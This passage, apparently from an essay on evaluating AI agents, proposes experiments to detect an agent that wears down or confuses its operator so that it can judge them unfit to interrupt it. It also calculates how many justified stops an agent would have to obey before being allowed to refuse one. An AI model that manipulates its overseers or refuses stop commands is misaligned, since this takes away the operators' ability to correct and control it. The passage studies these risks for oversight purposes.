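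Testing whether the agent influences the operator requires a separate experiment, because copied conversations leave out what the agent did to produce them. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to work with an agent that loses credit when they interrupt it or one that doesn't. Independent judges, unaware of which agent each volunteer had, would then rate how alert the volunteers seemed. If volunteers who worked with the first agent seemed more tired and confused, the agent would be causing the signs it used to judge them unfit.

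An agent that did well in all these tests might reasonably be allowed to raise a doubt, for example by calling a colleague about a new payee. Letting it refuse a stop would require far more evidence. To be 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than 1 in 100 justified stops, testers would need to see it obey about 300 in a row. For fewer than 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. Most firms will never see that many justified stops, and each new version of the model would need testing again.
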